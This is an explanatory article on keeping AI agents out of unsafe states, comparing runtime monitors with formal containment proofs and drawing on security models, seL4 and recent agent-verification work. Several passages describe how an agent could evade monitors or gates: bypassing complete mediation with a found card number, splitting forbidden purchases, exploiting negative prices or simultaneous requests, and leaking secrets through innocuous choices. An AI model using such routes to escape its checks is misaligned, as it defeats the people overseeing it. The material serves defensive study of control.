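# Runtime monitoring of deployed AI systems: detecting impending unsafe states versus proving containment

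## What are the two ways to keep a running AI system out of unsafe states?

The two ways to keep a running system out of unsafe situations are runtime monitoring and proof. Runtime monitoring means observing a system while it operates to detect whether it is breaking a rule or is about to break one. Engineers have long used it in aircraft, power plants and computer networks, and developers now apply it to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Proof happens before the system starts, when its designers show mathematically that no step it can take leads to an outcome they have ruled out.

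A proof covers every possible run, including runs nobody has thought of, but it holds only for the system as its designers described it. A monitor checks the system as it actually runs, but it may react too late or miss the problem altogether. Computer security specialists worked with both ideas long before anyone built an AI agent, and much of the vocabulary comes from their field.

### Basic terms

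Suppose an agent buys office supplies. It may spend at most 5 units per step, and its total spending must never exceed 100.

The *state* of a system is everything about it and its surroundings that matters for safety at a given moment. For the spending agent, this is mostly the total spent so far. A careful designer would also count orders that the shop has accepted but not yet billed, because an agent that has spent 92 units and has another 10 on order has in effect already overspent. A *step* takes the system from one state to the next, here through a purchase. The *trace* of a run is the sequence of its states or actions, such as totals of 0, 5, 9, 9 and 12. Anyone watching a run sees only the trace so far.

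A *specification* defines, in a formal language or in ordinary words, which states or sequences of actions are unsafe. An example is "The total must never exceed 100." A *secure state* is one that the policy allows, and every other state is unsafe, so a total of 100 is secure and a total of 101 is not. As long as the limit of 5 units per step holds, the agent needs at least 21 steps to get from zero to an unsafe state, and a single purchase can take it there only when the total is already at least 96.

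A *runtime monitor* is a component that observes the running system and judges whether it is unsafe or about to be. The *fallback* is what the system does once the monitor intervenes, such as stopping, undoing the last action or handing over to a person. For the spending agent, a reasonable fallback might be to freeze the payment card and message the office manager.

### Secure states and failures in computer security

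The classic work on proof is Bell and LaPadula's *Secure Computer Systems* (1973), a report on military-style computers shared by many users with different clearances. In their model, a state records which programs currently have access to which files, along with each program's clearance and each file's classification. A state is secure if no program has access to a file above its clearance or outside its need to know, and is a "compromise" otherwise. Bell and LaPadula then set a condition on single steps and proved, by induction, that a system that starts in a secure state and meets the condition at every step never reaches a compromise. They wanted "absolute rather than probabilistic determinacy", but acknowledged that the theorem applies only if the system guarantees that nothing can get around the rule for its steps. McLean later objected, in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem"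 of Bell and LaPadula*, that one can prove the same theorem for models that are obviously not secure.

For the spending agent, the equivalent would be payment software that processes a purchase only if the new total would be 100 or less. Because the total starts at zero, it can never pass 100 as long as every purchase goes through this software, whether the agent is careful, confused or under an attacker's control. This approach is appealing largely because the proof is about the payment software and doesn't require understanding the language model.

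Designers who rely on detection, by contrast, expect something to go wrong and aim for the system to end up in a secure state anyway. Two widely used security documents contain requirements of this sort.

One is requirement FPT_FLS.1 in the Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. It reads, "The TSF shall preserve a secure state when the following types of failures occur", followed by a blank. Whoever writes the requirements for a particular product fills the blank with a list of failures. The TSF is the product's security functionality, meaning the parts that enforce its security requirements. The explanatory notes define a secure state more narrowly than Bell and LaPadula did, as one in which the TSF's data are consistent and the TSF continues to work correctly. The failures are those of the TSF itself, from equipment that needs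 repair to faults that a restart will fix.

FPT_FLS.1 is therefore about the failure of the guard. It would cover a crash of the payment software but not a foolish purchase by the agent. The wording also does not require detection. For example, a door that locks when the power goes out preserves a secure state without detecting anything.

The other requirement is control SC-24, "Fail in Known State", from *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An organization that adopts SC-24 specifies the types of failure it covers and the components on which they occur, the known state to which the system must fail, and the information the system must preserve as it fails. NIST published the current revision of the catalogue in 2020, and its August 2025 changes did not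 affect this control. According to NIST's glossary entry *Fail to Known State*, the practical reason to choose the state beforehand is that a system that fails into an arbitrary state may injure people or destroy property.

The same catalogue explicitly covers detection under a design principle that NIST calls secure failure and recovery. A system that follows this principle can detect "(within limits) actual and impending failure" in every phase of operation, from start-up to maintenance. It can then shut down, work around the broken component, or roll back to an earlier secure state. Under the principle's definition, a component fails when its behavior deviates from what its designers specified or expected "for an explicitly documented input".

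Both requirements leave the types of failure for someone else to fill in, which is sensible in documents that have to serve very different products. But this means that detection needs a specification just as a proof does, so designers who cannot write a complete one do not avoid the problem by choosing detection. A product that lists only "loss of power" satisfies the wording of FPT_FLS.1, and the requirement then does nothing about any other failure. If the spending agent's developers list only "the ledger stops responding", an agent that orders the same printer twice will set off no alarm.

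A record of past behavior can partly replace a written rule, and the Common Criteria include a component that detects anomalies by comparing activity with such a record. Someone still has to choose which activities to measure and how large a deviation counts as an anomaly. NIST's definition of failure is also hard to apply to language models, because their input can be any text and very little of it is "explicitly documented".

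### Logging, alarms and blocking

NIST uses the word "monitoring" for everything from incident monitoring to field studies of AI systems after their release. Rao, Keller and colleagues sort such activities into categories in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drawing on three workshops with practitioners and a literature review. For the safety of a single run, the most important distinction is between logging, raising an alarm and blocking. Suppose the spending agent has spent 98 units and is about to buy something for 4.

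With logging, the software records the purchase that brings the total to 102, and somebody reads the record later. The reader may learn why it happened and fix the system before its next run, but the overspending has already happened. A log's usefulness also depends on what it records. In an example from the Common Criteria, the lowest level of audit records successful changes to users' security attributes, and only the next level up includes every attempt. A log of successes alone would omit some of the most useful evidence about an agent that repeatedly tries and fails to overspend.

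An alarm goes off during the run, either at 102, when the agent has already broken the rule, or at 90, when there is still some room, depending on the design. Either way, a person or another program has to respond, and the agent may keep buying things in the meantime. The Common Criteria treat recording events, analyzing the records and responding automatically as separate functions. A drastic response, such as ending the offending process or disabling a user account, can limit the damage and prevent a repetition, but it still comes after the event that triggered it. Earlier warning is difficult to get. According to the standard's notes on attack detection, a tool can rarely, if ever, establish with certainty that a violation is imminent.

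Blocking means checking an action before it takes effect. When the total is 98 and the limit is 100, the payment software described earlier rejects a purchase of 4 because the sum would exceed the limit, so the total stays at 98. A monitor that works this way is a *gate*, or "reference monitor" in the security literature. Gates blur the line between proof and monitoring, because they operate during the run but their designers can prove in advance what they will never let through.

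A recent example for AI agents is *Soteria* (2026), a system that checks an agent's plan before execution and then blocks any tool call that would violate a rule. A tool call is a request from the language model to other software, such as a database. In tests the agent completed its tasks 1.7 times as often as under the best competing methods, with no violations of the specification. The specification is a set of logical formulas about sequences of tool calls, which a language model translated from the written policy. The developers then checked the policy clause by clause to confirm that each rule about state-changing actions that the monitor could enforce at the level of tool calls had at least one formula. The count of zero violations covers only these formulas, so it excludes harm that the policy did not mention or that does not show up in tool calls.

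Researchers in runtime verification, the academic field that studies monitors, also use the word "monitor" in different ways. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes the field's task as observing a running system and raising an alarm when something goes wrong, or confirming that the behavior conforms to the specification. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) defines a verification monitor as one that checks a live or stored run without influencing the program. The taxonomy in *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019) allows for monitors with an "active" reaction, which affects the run. So an AI agent that "has runtime monitoring" may or may not have anything that would stop a harmful action.

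### Why AI agents make the choice hard

A proof about a system needs an accurate description of what the system can do. Bollig distinguishes white-box systems, for which such a description exists, from black-box systems, which an observer can learn about only by watching them run. Model checking can establish in advance whether a rule holds in every run of a white-box system. A language model's developers have every number inside it, but its code mostly multiplies large tables of those numbers, and no line of it concerns budgets or purchases. It is therefore close to a black box for predicting what the agent will buy. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, trace the difficulty to the fact that these models produce plans by statistical pattern matching rather than sound logical inference, so a plan can read well and still violate a safety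 rule. They found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's whole task.

An agent's actions are also open-ended. A thermostat can only turn the heating on or off, so its designer can examine both cases. An agent with a web browser and a command line can do things that nobody listed, in plans of no fixed length, and may plan differently when it gets the same request again. Blocking one action may not prevent the result, because the agent may reach it another way. In one study that Dantas and colleagues discuss, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that carried out transactions for customers. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

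Many harms also depend on context. The same 4-unit gift card purchase is harmless if the office manager asked for it and theft if the instruction came from a stranger's email. Other harms emerge only over a sequence of steps, as when an agent splits one forbidden purchase into several small ones. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) notes that checks on one call or message at a time cannot express properties of a whole trace. Current practice usually seems to have this limitation. Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but they find that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a run.

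The review treats specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, when language models translated requirements from ordinary language into a formal planning language, only about a quarter to a third of the translations preserved the meaning. The review grades seven of its nine main claims as very low certainty, and most rest on one or two studies in narrow domains, so the exact percentages may well change. The broader claim that rules for agents are hard to write down precisely is more believable than any of the figures, because the gift card example shows the problem without a benchmark.

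Designers can thus prove a good deal about the payment software around an agent but little about the agent itself. They can monitor the agent without understanding it, but only for problems they can describe. Does the distinction between proof and detection help someone designing a monitor for an AI agent, given that a gate already combines the two? And how useful is detection when nobody can say exactly which states are unsafe?

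## What does a proof of containment establish, and how much of it is possible for AI agents?

Containment means keeping all of a system's effects within stated limits, whatever the system tries to do. A proof of containment usually works by induction, the method mathematicians use to show that something holds for every whole number. Take a set S of states. The designers have to show two things:

1. The initial state is in S.
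2. Every possible step from a state in S ends in a state in S.

It follows that every state the system can reach is in S. The system starts in S, and if it is in S after n steps, it is still in S after n + 1, because no step leads out of S. The designers therefore only have to check single steps, even if there are infinitely many possible runs. A condition that holds at the start and that every possible step preserves is called an *invariant*.

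### A proof for the spending agent

In the simplest version of the spending agent, the state is the total spent so far, and S contains every total up to 100. The payment software is the gate, and it allows a purchase of cost c only if spent + c ≤ 100. The total starts at 0, which is in S. If the gate allows a purchase, the new total is spent + c, which the gate has just checked is at most 100. If the gate refuses, the total does not change. Either way the total remains in S, so it never exceeds 100.

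This argument holds for any agent, because even one far more capable than its designers can't make 98 + 4 come to 100 or less. But it depends on two assumptions about the agent's surroundings. Every purchase has to pass through the gate, a condition security engineers call *complete mediation*, and the stated costs have to be true. An agent that finds the office manager's own card number in an old email can shop without the gate, and a more capable agent is more likely to find it. A free trial with a stated cost of 0 may bill 30 units next month.

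The proof gets harder once the shop bills late. Let b be the amount billed so far and p the amount on order but not yet billed. Suppose the gate compares only b + c with 100. When b is 92, it allows an order of 5 units and then another order of 5, because the shop has not yet billed the first. Anyone who writes out the proof will find the mistake, because the arrival of a bill is also a step, and the second bill takes b from 97 to 102, so "b is at most 100" is not an invariant.

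The fix is to prove the stronger claim that b + p never exceeds 100, and to have the gate check that b + p + c is at most 100. An order then raises the sum b + p only after the gate has checked it, and a bill moves money from p to b without changing the sum. If p is never negative, b can't exceed 100 either. But p stays at zero or above only if the gate refuses negative prices. Otherwise the agent could place an order priced at −50 that the shop never bills, and then spend 150. Looking for a condition that holds after every step exposes many such loopholes, which is much of its value.

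### The Basic Security Theorem and System Z

Which states belong in S is fairly clear for a budget but not for secrecy. Bell and LaPadula called their inductive result the Basic Security Theorem. *Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean, 1987) examines a version in which a secure state must meet three conditions. The first two concern clearance and need to know, which a table of permissions records for each program. The third bars an ordinary program that is reading at one level from having write access at a lower level, since it could then copy secrets downward. By the theorem, a system is secure if and only if it starts in a secure state, no step grants access that would break a condition in the new state, and every step withdraws any existing access that the new state no longer permits.

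This establishes very little about secrecy. In his earlier comment on the theorem, McLean reversed the condition on writing, so that programs could copy secret information into unclassified files, and then proved the corresponding theorem in the same way. An equivalent theorem exists for any definition of a secure state, because the result is about induction. McLean also pointed out that the theorem, as Bell and LaPadula stated it in a 1976 report, was false on a technicality, because their definition of a secure system put no condition on the initial state.

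His 1987 paper added a famous example, System Z, which starts in a secure state and has only one kind of step. Whenever a program requests any kind of access to a file, the system downgrades every program and file to the lowest level, enters the permission in the table and grants the access. No program is then reading above its clearance, because only one level is left. Every state therefore meets the definition of secure, even though every program can read every secret.

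The spending example has a counterpart to System Z. Suppose the software stores the limit as a number that steps can change, and its designers define a secure state as one in which the total is no higher than the limit. A payment system that raises the limit whenever a purchase would push the total above it always satisfies this definition, so the agent can spend a million units without leaving S.

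McLean concluded that a definition of security had to restrict the steps between states as well as the states themselves. In his own version, no single step may both grant an access and change a security level. He admitted that this was still too lax about levels, since the system could lower a file's classification while nobody was using it and grant the access afterwards. He suspected that security was a family of related concepts rather than a single one, and recommended working out the right one for each application.

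Some of the model's defenders replied that it implicitly included a "tranquility" principle, under which the classification of files in use never changes. McLean answered that the principle was not part of the published model, and that one of the model's own example rules violated it. Bell (1988) wrote in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security* that he and LaPadula had deliberately defined "security" as three desirable properties and had never claimed to capture everything people mean by the word. Designers who dislike System Z's rule can add tranquility to the definition.

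Bell also described a system whose designers would want the rule. Soldiers working as forward observers carry a computer that has to destroy its secrets if the enemy is about to capture it. The computer overwrites every file and then downgrades all of them to unclassified. The model is not detailed enough to include the overwriting, so it shows only the downgrading, which looks just like System Z. Bell said of the theorem that being inductive did not justify a property and was "just a pleasant characteristic".

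The two men disagreed about what a model is for, but neither thought that the theorem could show whether a definition of security is the right one. Bell also objected that a single example cannot support a claim about all state-based definitions, and he seems to have been right. If the state of the payment system includes the last limit that the office manager approved, then "the limit in force is the approved one" is a condition on states, and it excludes the runaway budget while still letting the manager raise the limit. But somebody has to think of adding that condition. System Z passed because its definition of a secure state left out how the levels had been set, and checking the proof would not have revealed the omission.

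### Proofs about agent software

The software that passes a language model's choices on to files and tools is often called a framework. Proofs about a framework are feasible because it is conventional code written by people. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to prove properties of PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework. They believe theirs is the first such proof for any agent framework.

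Moon and Varshney treat the language model the same way as in the budget proof. In the Dafny code, the model is a procedure with no body that may return any value of type `Action`. The proof therefore has to work for every sequence of choices, including those of a model trying to cause harm. Moon and Varshney wrote an abstract description of permitted behavior and a more detailed description of how the framework operates. They showed that the two start in matching states and that each step of the detailed version matches a permitted step of the abstract one. By induction, no sequence of actions can make the framework do something the policy forbids.

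Under the policy, the agent may read files only inside its workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps. The interface offers four kinds of action. Dafny translates the verified program into Python, and when Moon and Varshney gave the Python version a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted ones.

These rules are useful but leave out most of what people worry about. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation, because judging them requires interpreting what the model writes. Their framework could enforce a budget limit, which depends only on the price and the total spent so far, but to stop an agent from buying gift cards for fraudsters, the designers would have to ban gift cards altogether. Their approach also offers little protection if the interface is broad. If "run this command"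 is a permitted action, an agent proven to take only permitted actions could still run any command.

The guarantee assumes complete mediation, so it also doesn't cover effects that bypass the interface, such as direct calls to other Python code, open network connections, or faults in the operating system and hardware. Moon and Varshney recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage, but developers normally test and audit sandboxes rather than prove them correct. As a warning, they cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that gave attackers extra privileges and went undisclosed for nearly ten years.

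The proof also does not cover timing and simultaneous events, which can matter even for a budget. If the total is 96 and two purchases of 4 units arrive together, the software may check both against that total before adding either. Both purchases then pass, and the total becomes 104.

The project's most instructive failure was in a specification. Language models wrote both the formal specifications and the proofs, so a model could write a specification that merely restated what the code did. To prevent this, Moon and Varshney had the model write the safety property without seeing the code. They also tested each specification by removing the substance of the proof and, separately, by planting a plausible error in it, and confirmed that Dafny rejected both versions. In a comparison run, they let the model see the code. The standard template for safety properties did not fit one workflow, and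 the model left the relevant field empty. The safety rule then applied to every entry in an empty list, so it was true whatever the agent did. This repeated the problem with System Z, because Dafny accepted the proof and the specification passed all the automatic checks built to catch empty specifications, without restricting the agent's behavior.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's workflow before the agent runs. Many developers lay out an agent's task as a graph, with steps such as "classify the email", "draft a reply" and "ask a person", and arrows for the permitted transitions. Agentproof extracts this graph from programs written in any of four common frameworks. Its structural checks can find steps that lead nowhere, loops without an exit, and paths that reach a sensitive tool without passing a human approval step. It also checks rules about the order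 of steps by following every path through the graph and tracking how far each rule has progressed. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph with 5,000 steps.

The developers wrote the 18 workflows used to test the tool, partly to include known mistakes. The tool found structural defects in 5 of them and a missing human approval step in 10, although some of those 10 were low-risk tasks that arguably needed no approval. Because it covers every path, it also found one rule violation that ten random runs of the same workflow had missed. These results show that the tool can find planted defects, but not how common such defects are in practice.

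Here too, a passed check may mean less than it appears to. Agentproof recognizes human approval steps in one of the frameworks by looking for the word "human" in their names, so a step called "human_review" that approves everything automatically would presumably pass. One of its sample rules, labeled "Deploy approval", requires an approval after each deployment and before the next one, as the rule language defines it, so a workflow that deploys first and asks afterwards complies. Agentproof does not analyze the contents of the language model's output, and it does not cover changes to the graph during a run unless someone repeats the check.

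### What the seL4 proof takes for granted

Proofs about agent frameworks are too new to have a track record, but proofs about the seL4 kernel have one. A kernel is the core of an operating system, and it controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with one another. The main seL4 proof shows that the kernel's C code behaves as its specification describes. Further proofs show that a kernel meeting this specification isolates programs from one another. On some processors, a separate check extends the result to the machine code that runs.

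*What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions that the proofs about the seL4 kernel depend on. About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on Arm processors have to be correct, as do about 1,200 lines that start the kernel up. The hardware has to work as the formal model describes, and nobody may have tampered with it. Devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets don't leak covers only the channels in the model, which don't include timing, so a program might still infer a secret from how long something takes. The verification also applies only to a kernel running on a single processor core, though an extension is under way (Heiser, 2026, *seL4*).

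One of the main benefits of the proof is that this list is short and specific, so reviewers can concentrate on a few small pieces instead of reading the whole kernel. seL4's record suggests that they should. Its developers report no functional defect in the verified code since they completed the main proof in 2009, despite continuous testing and more than a decade of use. Over the same period, they found small defects in every class of code that the proof assumes to be correct.

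*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a similar case. The program was a version of zlib, a compression library, verified in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. The author tested it on many unusual inputs and found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that the verified program needed to run.

So a proof depends on its assumptions as well as on its definition of "secure", which was the lesson of System Z. In these two cases, the assumptions failed while the definition held up. This may partly reflect what is easy to notice, since a crash in the start-up code is obvious and a specification that permits the wrong thing may not be. The seL4 developers test even verified code to confirm that the specification matches what they intended. Heiser explains that another proof can't replace these tests because people's expectations of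 a specification are informal, which leaves nothing formal to prove it against.

The effort of producing proofs used to be the other major obstacle. The first seL4 proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code, and Heiser estimates that effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size. Language models are quickly reducing this effort. Moon and Varshney's pipeline used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) per run, and Dafny checked each resulting proof in under three seconds. PocketFlow is tiny and its policy is simple, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for seL4. Somebody also still has to read the specification and decide whether it is the right one.

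### The argument that containment is impossible

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that no proof of this kind can work for a sufficiently advanced machine. A journal published their paper in 2021, and it received wide press coverage. They make things easy for the defenders by supposing that someone has already written down, in a precise programming language, perfectly reliable rules for keeping people safe. Their premises are as follows:

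1. A superintelligent machine runs a program R on an input D, which represents the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the result.
2. R can imitate any computer program, and D can include any input to such a program. R's language also contains an operation that harms people and finishes in finite time.
3. To contain the machine is to have a control procedure that prevents R from acting on D when this would harm people, and allows it otherwise.
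4. Such a procedure has to decide, for every R and D, whether the run would do harm. It must always finish and always be right.

The proof then uses a result from the 1930s, when Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no general procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. For any program T and input I, one can build a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then performs the harmful operation. This new program does harm if and only if T stops on I. A procedure that could always recognize harm could therefore always determine whether a program stops, which is impossible, so nobody can write the control procedure.

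The derivation is valid, so the dispute is about the premises. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), objects that the result concerns a single procedure for all programs, whereas engineers need to verify only the program they are working on. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They accept that verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as train scheduling software, but think that a machine capable of helping with epidemics or climate change can't be restricted in this way. CSER replied that even these problems don't require a machine to run arbitrary programs, and that designers could build a machine that doesn't run them.

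That may be true of some future design, but it helps less with present AI agents, many of which write and run new programs all day. A better reply starts from the final clause of the third premise. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as contained only if the control procedure allows every harmless run, but a gate doesn't have to. It can allow what it can show to be safe and refuse everything else, including cases it cannot decide. The payment software doesn't have to predict what the agent will do. It compares a sum with 100, which takes an instant even if no one could analyze how the agent calculated the price.

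The theorem does establish that a checker that always gives an answer and never lets a harmful program through must refuse some harmless ones, since otherwise it would solve Turing's problem. These refusals matter little for the budget gate, which might refuse a purchase that the agent intended to return the same afternoon. They could be a serious problem for an agent that writes software, because the gate would have to judge whole programs, and a cautious gate would turn most of them away. Designers can reduce these refusals by judging effects, for example by letting any program run inside a sandbox and checking only the actions that leave it. They can also require the agent to supply a proof along with the program, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In all of these designs, the gate has to recognize a bad action from what it can observe, which limits the rules it can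 enforce.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs about much more than a gate. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that provable safety is the only path to controllable general AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, described a family of approaches that combine a formal safety specification, a model of the world, and a verifier. The verifier produces a certificate, which anyone can check, that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. This guarantee may be quantitative.

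This could in principle cover the harms PocketFlow's rules leave out. For the spending agent, the specification might be that the chance of losing money to fraud stays below one in ten thousand. The world model would have to describe shops, fraudsters and how often each kind of email is genuine. With such a model, a verifier could approve the gift card the manager asked for and reject the one a stranger asked for.

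The main criticism is that somebody still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. Zac Hatfield-Dodds made this point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and said that the scheme therefore moves the problem without solving it. He would rather people worked on threat modelling, which means working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024) that engineers have known the practical limits of formal verification for decades, and that people should be extremely skeptical of promises of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

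Advocates took these objections seriously. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls them the two most substantive critiques on record. In a reply beneath *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew a different conclusion. He expected much more powerful adversaries within a decade and AI systems much better at mathematics, so he thought the past unpopularity of formal methods was a poor guide to their future. AI systems have since become much better at mathematics, as he expected. This weakens the part of Dickson's case that rests on the labor of writing proofs, but a model that writes excellent proofs can still start from a wrong description of the world.

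The largest practical attempt is Safeguarded AI, a program that Dalrymple founded at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the agency had cancelled plans to train specialized AI for the program because general models were acquiring the necessary skills anyway. His leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and similar infrastructure.

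In May 2026 Nora Ammann, the program's new director, restated its aims in *Safeguarded AI*. She wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that £18 million once meant for training AI would go to verification tools. The first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to the critics, but the critics' objection hardly applies to the new targets. A firewall handles data packets whose format is known exactly, so its designers need a far simpler model of the world than the designers of an agent that answers a stranger's email.

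Ammann still pursues the more ambitious applications, including energy grids and medical devices. She acknowledges that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and surrounding assumptions, which people must then understand and audit carefully. Her plans also include runtime monitors that compare incoming observations with the mathematical model of the environment and flag discrepancies. In some of the systems she envisages, the certificate would cover a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller together. The proof would then depend on the monitor detecting trouble early enough for the backup to take over.

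## What can a monitor enforce when it sees only the run so far?

A monitor has only the trace so far. It can't observe what the agent will do next, or what the agent would have done if an email or a file had been different. Some rules are easy to enforce from this trace alone, and others are impossible for any monitor to enforce.

### Safety and liveness

Leslie Lamport distinguished two basic kinds of rule in 1977, and Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave the distinction its standard mathematical form in 1985. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens. Every run that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. "The total must never exceed 100" is a safety property because a run that reaches 101 has broken the rule, even if the agent returns everything the next day.

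A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. Some continuation of the run satisfies it, whatever has happened so far. An example is "After every order, the agent eventually notifies the office manager." If the agent ordered paper on Monday and has not notified the manager by Friday, it can still do so on Saturday, so no finite trace proves that it has broken the rule.

Alpern and Schneider showed that every rule about single runs combines a safety property with a liveness property, as in "Buy the paper without exceeding the budget." A deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. If the agent must notify the manager within an hour and doesn't, nothing it does later can undo the violation.

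### What a monitor can enforce by halting a run

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if all it can do is observe a run and halt it before a forbidden step. Firewalls and most protection mechanisms in operating systems are of this type. The argument has three steps:

1. The monitor observes one run, so the policy has to be one that each run satisfies or breaks on its own.
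2. The run may end at any moment, so the monitor can't let an unacceptable trace stand in the hope that later steps will put it right. An unacceptable beginning must therefore make the whole run unacceptable.
3. The monitor has to halt a bad run after finitely many steps, so every unacceptable run must have an unacceptable finite beginning.

Together, these conditions describe a safety property, so a monitor that can only halt runs can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. The one-hour deadline is a safety property, but the monitor can't enforce it, because halting the agent after 59 minutes doesn't send the message or prevent the deadline from passing.

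Several halting monitors running side by side enforce all their policies at once, so designers can split a complicated policy into simple ones. A monitor for a stricter policy also enforces the original policy, but it halts some harmless runs, and the strictest possible policy forbids everything.

### "No upload after reading a secret file"

Schneider represents such policies as automata, simple machines that move between internal conditions as they process each action. His example forbids sending a message after reading a file. A version for the office agent forbids uploads after the agent has read a secret file, and needs only two conditions, "clean" and "exposed". The automaton starts clean and becomes exposed when the agent reads a secret file. It then accepts every action except an upload.

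| Step | The agent's action | Condition afterwards | Verdict on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the public price list | Clean | Undecided |
| 2 | Uploads an order form | Clean | Undecided |
| 3 | Reads the secret salary file | Exposed | Undecided |
| 4 | Saves a summary on its own disk | Exposed | Undecided |
| 5 | Tries to upload the summary | None: the automaton rejects the action | Violated, if the upload goes ahead |

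A gate running this automaton blocks step 5. It has to store only one fact, however long the run is. A filter that checked each call separately couldn't enforce the rule, because steps 2 and 5 are both uploads and differ only in what came before them.

The verdicts in the last column come from a three-valued version of temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences. Bauer and colleagues described this version, and *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) showed how to derive the meaning of a complex rule from the meanings of its parts. A rule is violated if every continuation of the trace breaks it, satisfied for good if every continuation satisfies it, and undecided otherwise. "The agent eventually sends the annual report" is satisfied for good as soon as the report goes out. The upload rule cannot be satisfied for good while the agent can still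 read files and upload them, so its verdict stays undecided throughout a run that follows it.

On one widely used definition, a rule is *monitorable* if at every point in every run some continuation would still produce a definite verdict. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) points out that the literature contains several competing definitions. Under this one, the upload rule qualifies because the agent could always go on to break it. The rule about notifying the manager after every order does not, because the agent can always place another order and can always send another message, so in an endless run the verdict is never decided. In practice most agent sessions end, and a monitor can then check for orders without a notification, but by then it is too late to prevent anything.

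### Monitors that hold back or add actions

Many monitors can do more than halt a run. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied *edit automata*, which can also suppress an action or insert one on the program's behalf. They required such a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the behavior of runs that already comply.

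Suppose the office requires a ledger entry for every order, and the agent places each order before writing the entry. The run breaks the rule when the agent places the order, but writing the entry repairs the violation, so the rule is not a safety property. A halting monitor can't enforce it properly, because the agent may stop before writing the entry if the monitor lets the order through, and halting the agent at the order can cut off a run that would have complied. An edit automaton can hold the order until the agent writes the entry and then release both, so no order goes out without an entry.

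Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce any reasonable *infinite renewal property*. A rule belongs to this class if an infinite run satisfies it exactly when infinitely many of the run's finite prefixes do. The class includes every safety property, some liveness properties and some rules that are neither.

The monitor in the ledger example can enforce more because it can delay actions, but delay limits its use for agents. If the agent needs the shop's order number to write the ledger entry, the agent waits for the order while the monitor waits for the entry, and neither can proceed.

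### Rules that depend on other possible runs

A monitor that sees only a single run can't enforce some rules, even if it can edit the agent's actions. Suppose the agent reads the salary file, then orders blue pens if the director earns more than 100,000 and black pens otherwise. Anyone who sees the order learns something about the salary. But the monitor would see the same order if the agent had chosen blue pens because they were cheaper. Whether information leaked depends on what the agent would have ordered if the file had been different, and the trace doesn't include that.

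Such a rule applies to the whole set of possible runs. Michael Clarkson and Schneider later named such rules *hyperproperties*. Halting more runs never breaks a safety property, but Schneider observed that removing runs can break a rule about information flow. A color the agent picks at random reveals nothing about the salary. If a gate halted every run in which the color and the salary failed to match, the color would reveal the salary in all the remaining runs.

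Designers deal with this by enforcing a stricter safety property instead. The upload rule is an example, since an agent that uploads nothing after reading the salaries can't leak them through an upload. But the rule also blocks harmless uploads, such as the lunch menu, and it still allows the pen order unless the designers treat orders as uploads too.

### When a gate turns detection into proof

Since the early 1970s, security engineers have made three demands on a gate:

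- Every relevant action has to pass through it, which is the complete mediation that the budget proof assumed.
- Nobody whom the gate restricts may be able to tamper with it.
- It has to be small enough for people to verify it thoroughly.

A gate that meets these demands prevents violations as well as detecting them. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) proves a version of this for AI agents. The result assumes that every effect passes through the gate and that the gate decides on one action at a time, with an accurate record of what has already happened. It also assumes that the gate rejects every action that would break the rule, and that a rejection or a crash of the gate actually stops the action. Under these assumptions, if the rule is a safety property, no sequence of completed actions breaks it. The proof uses the same induction as for the budget, with traces in place of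 totals.

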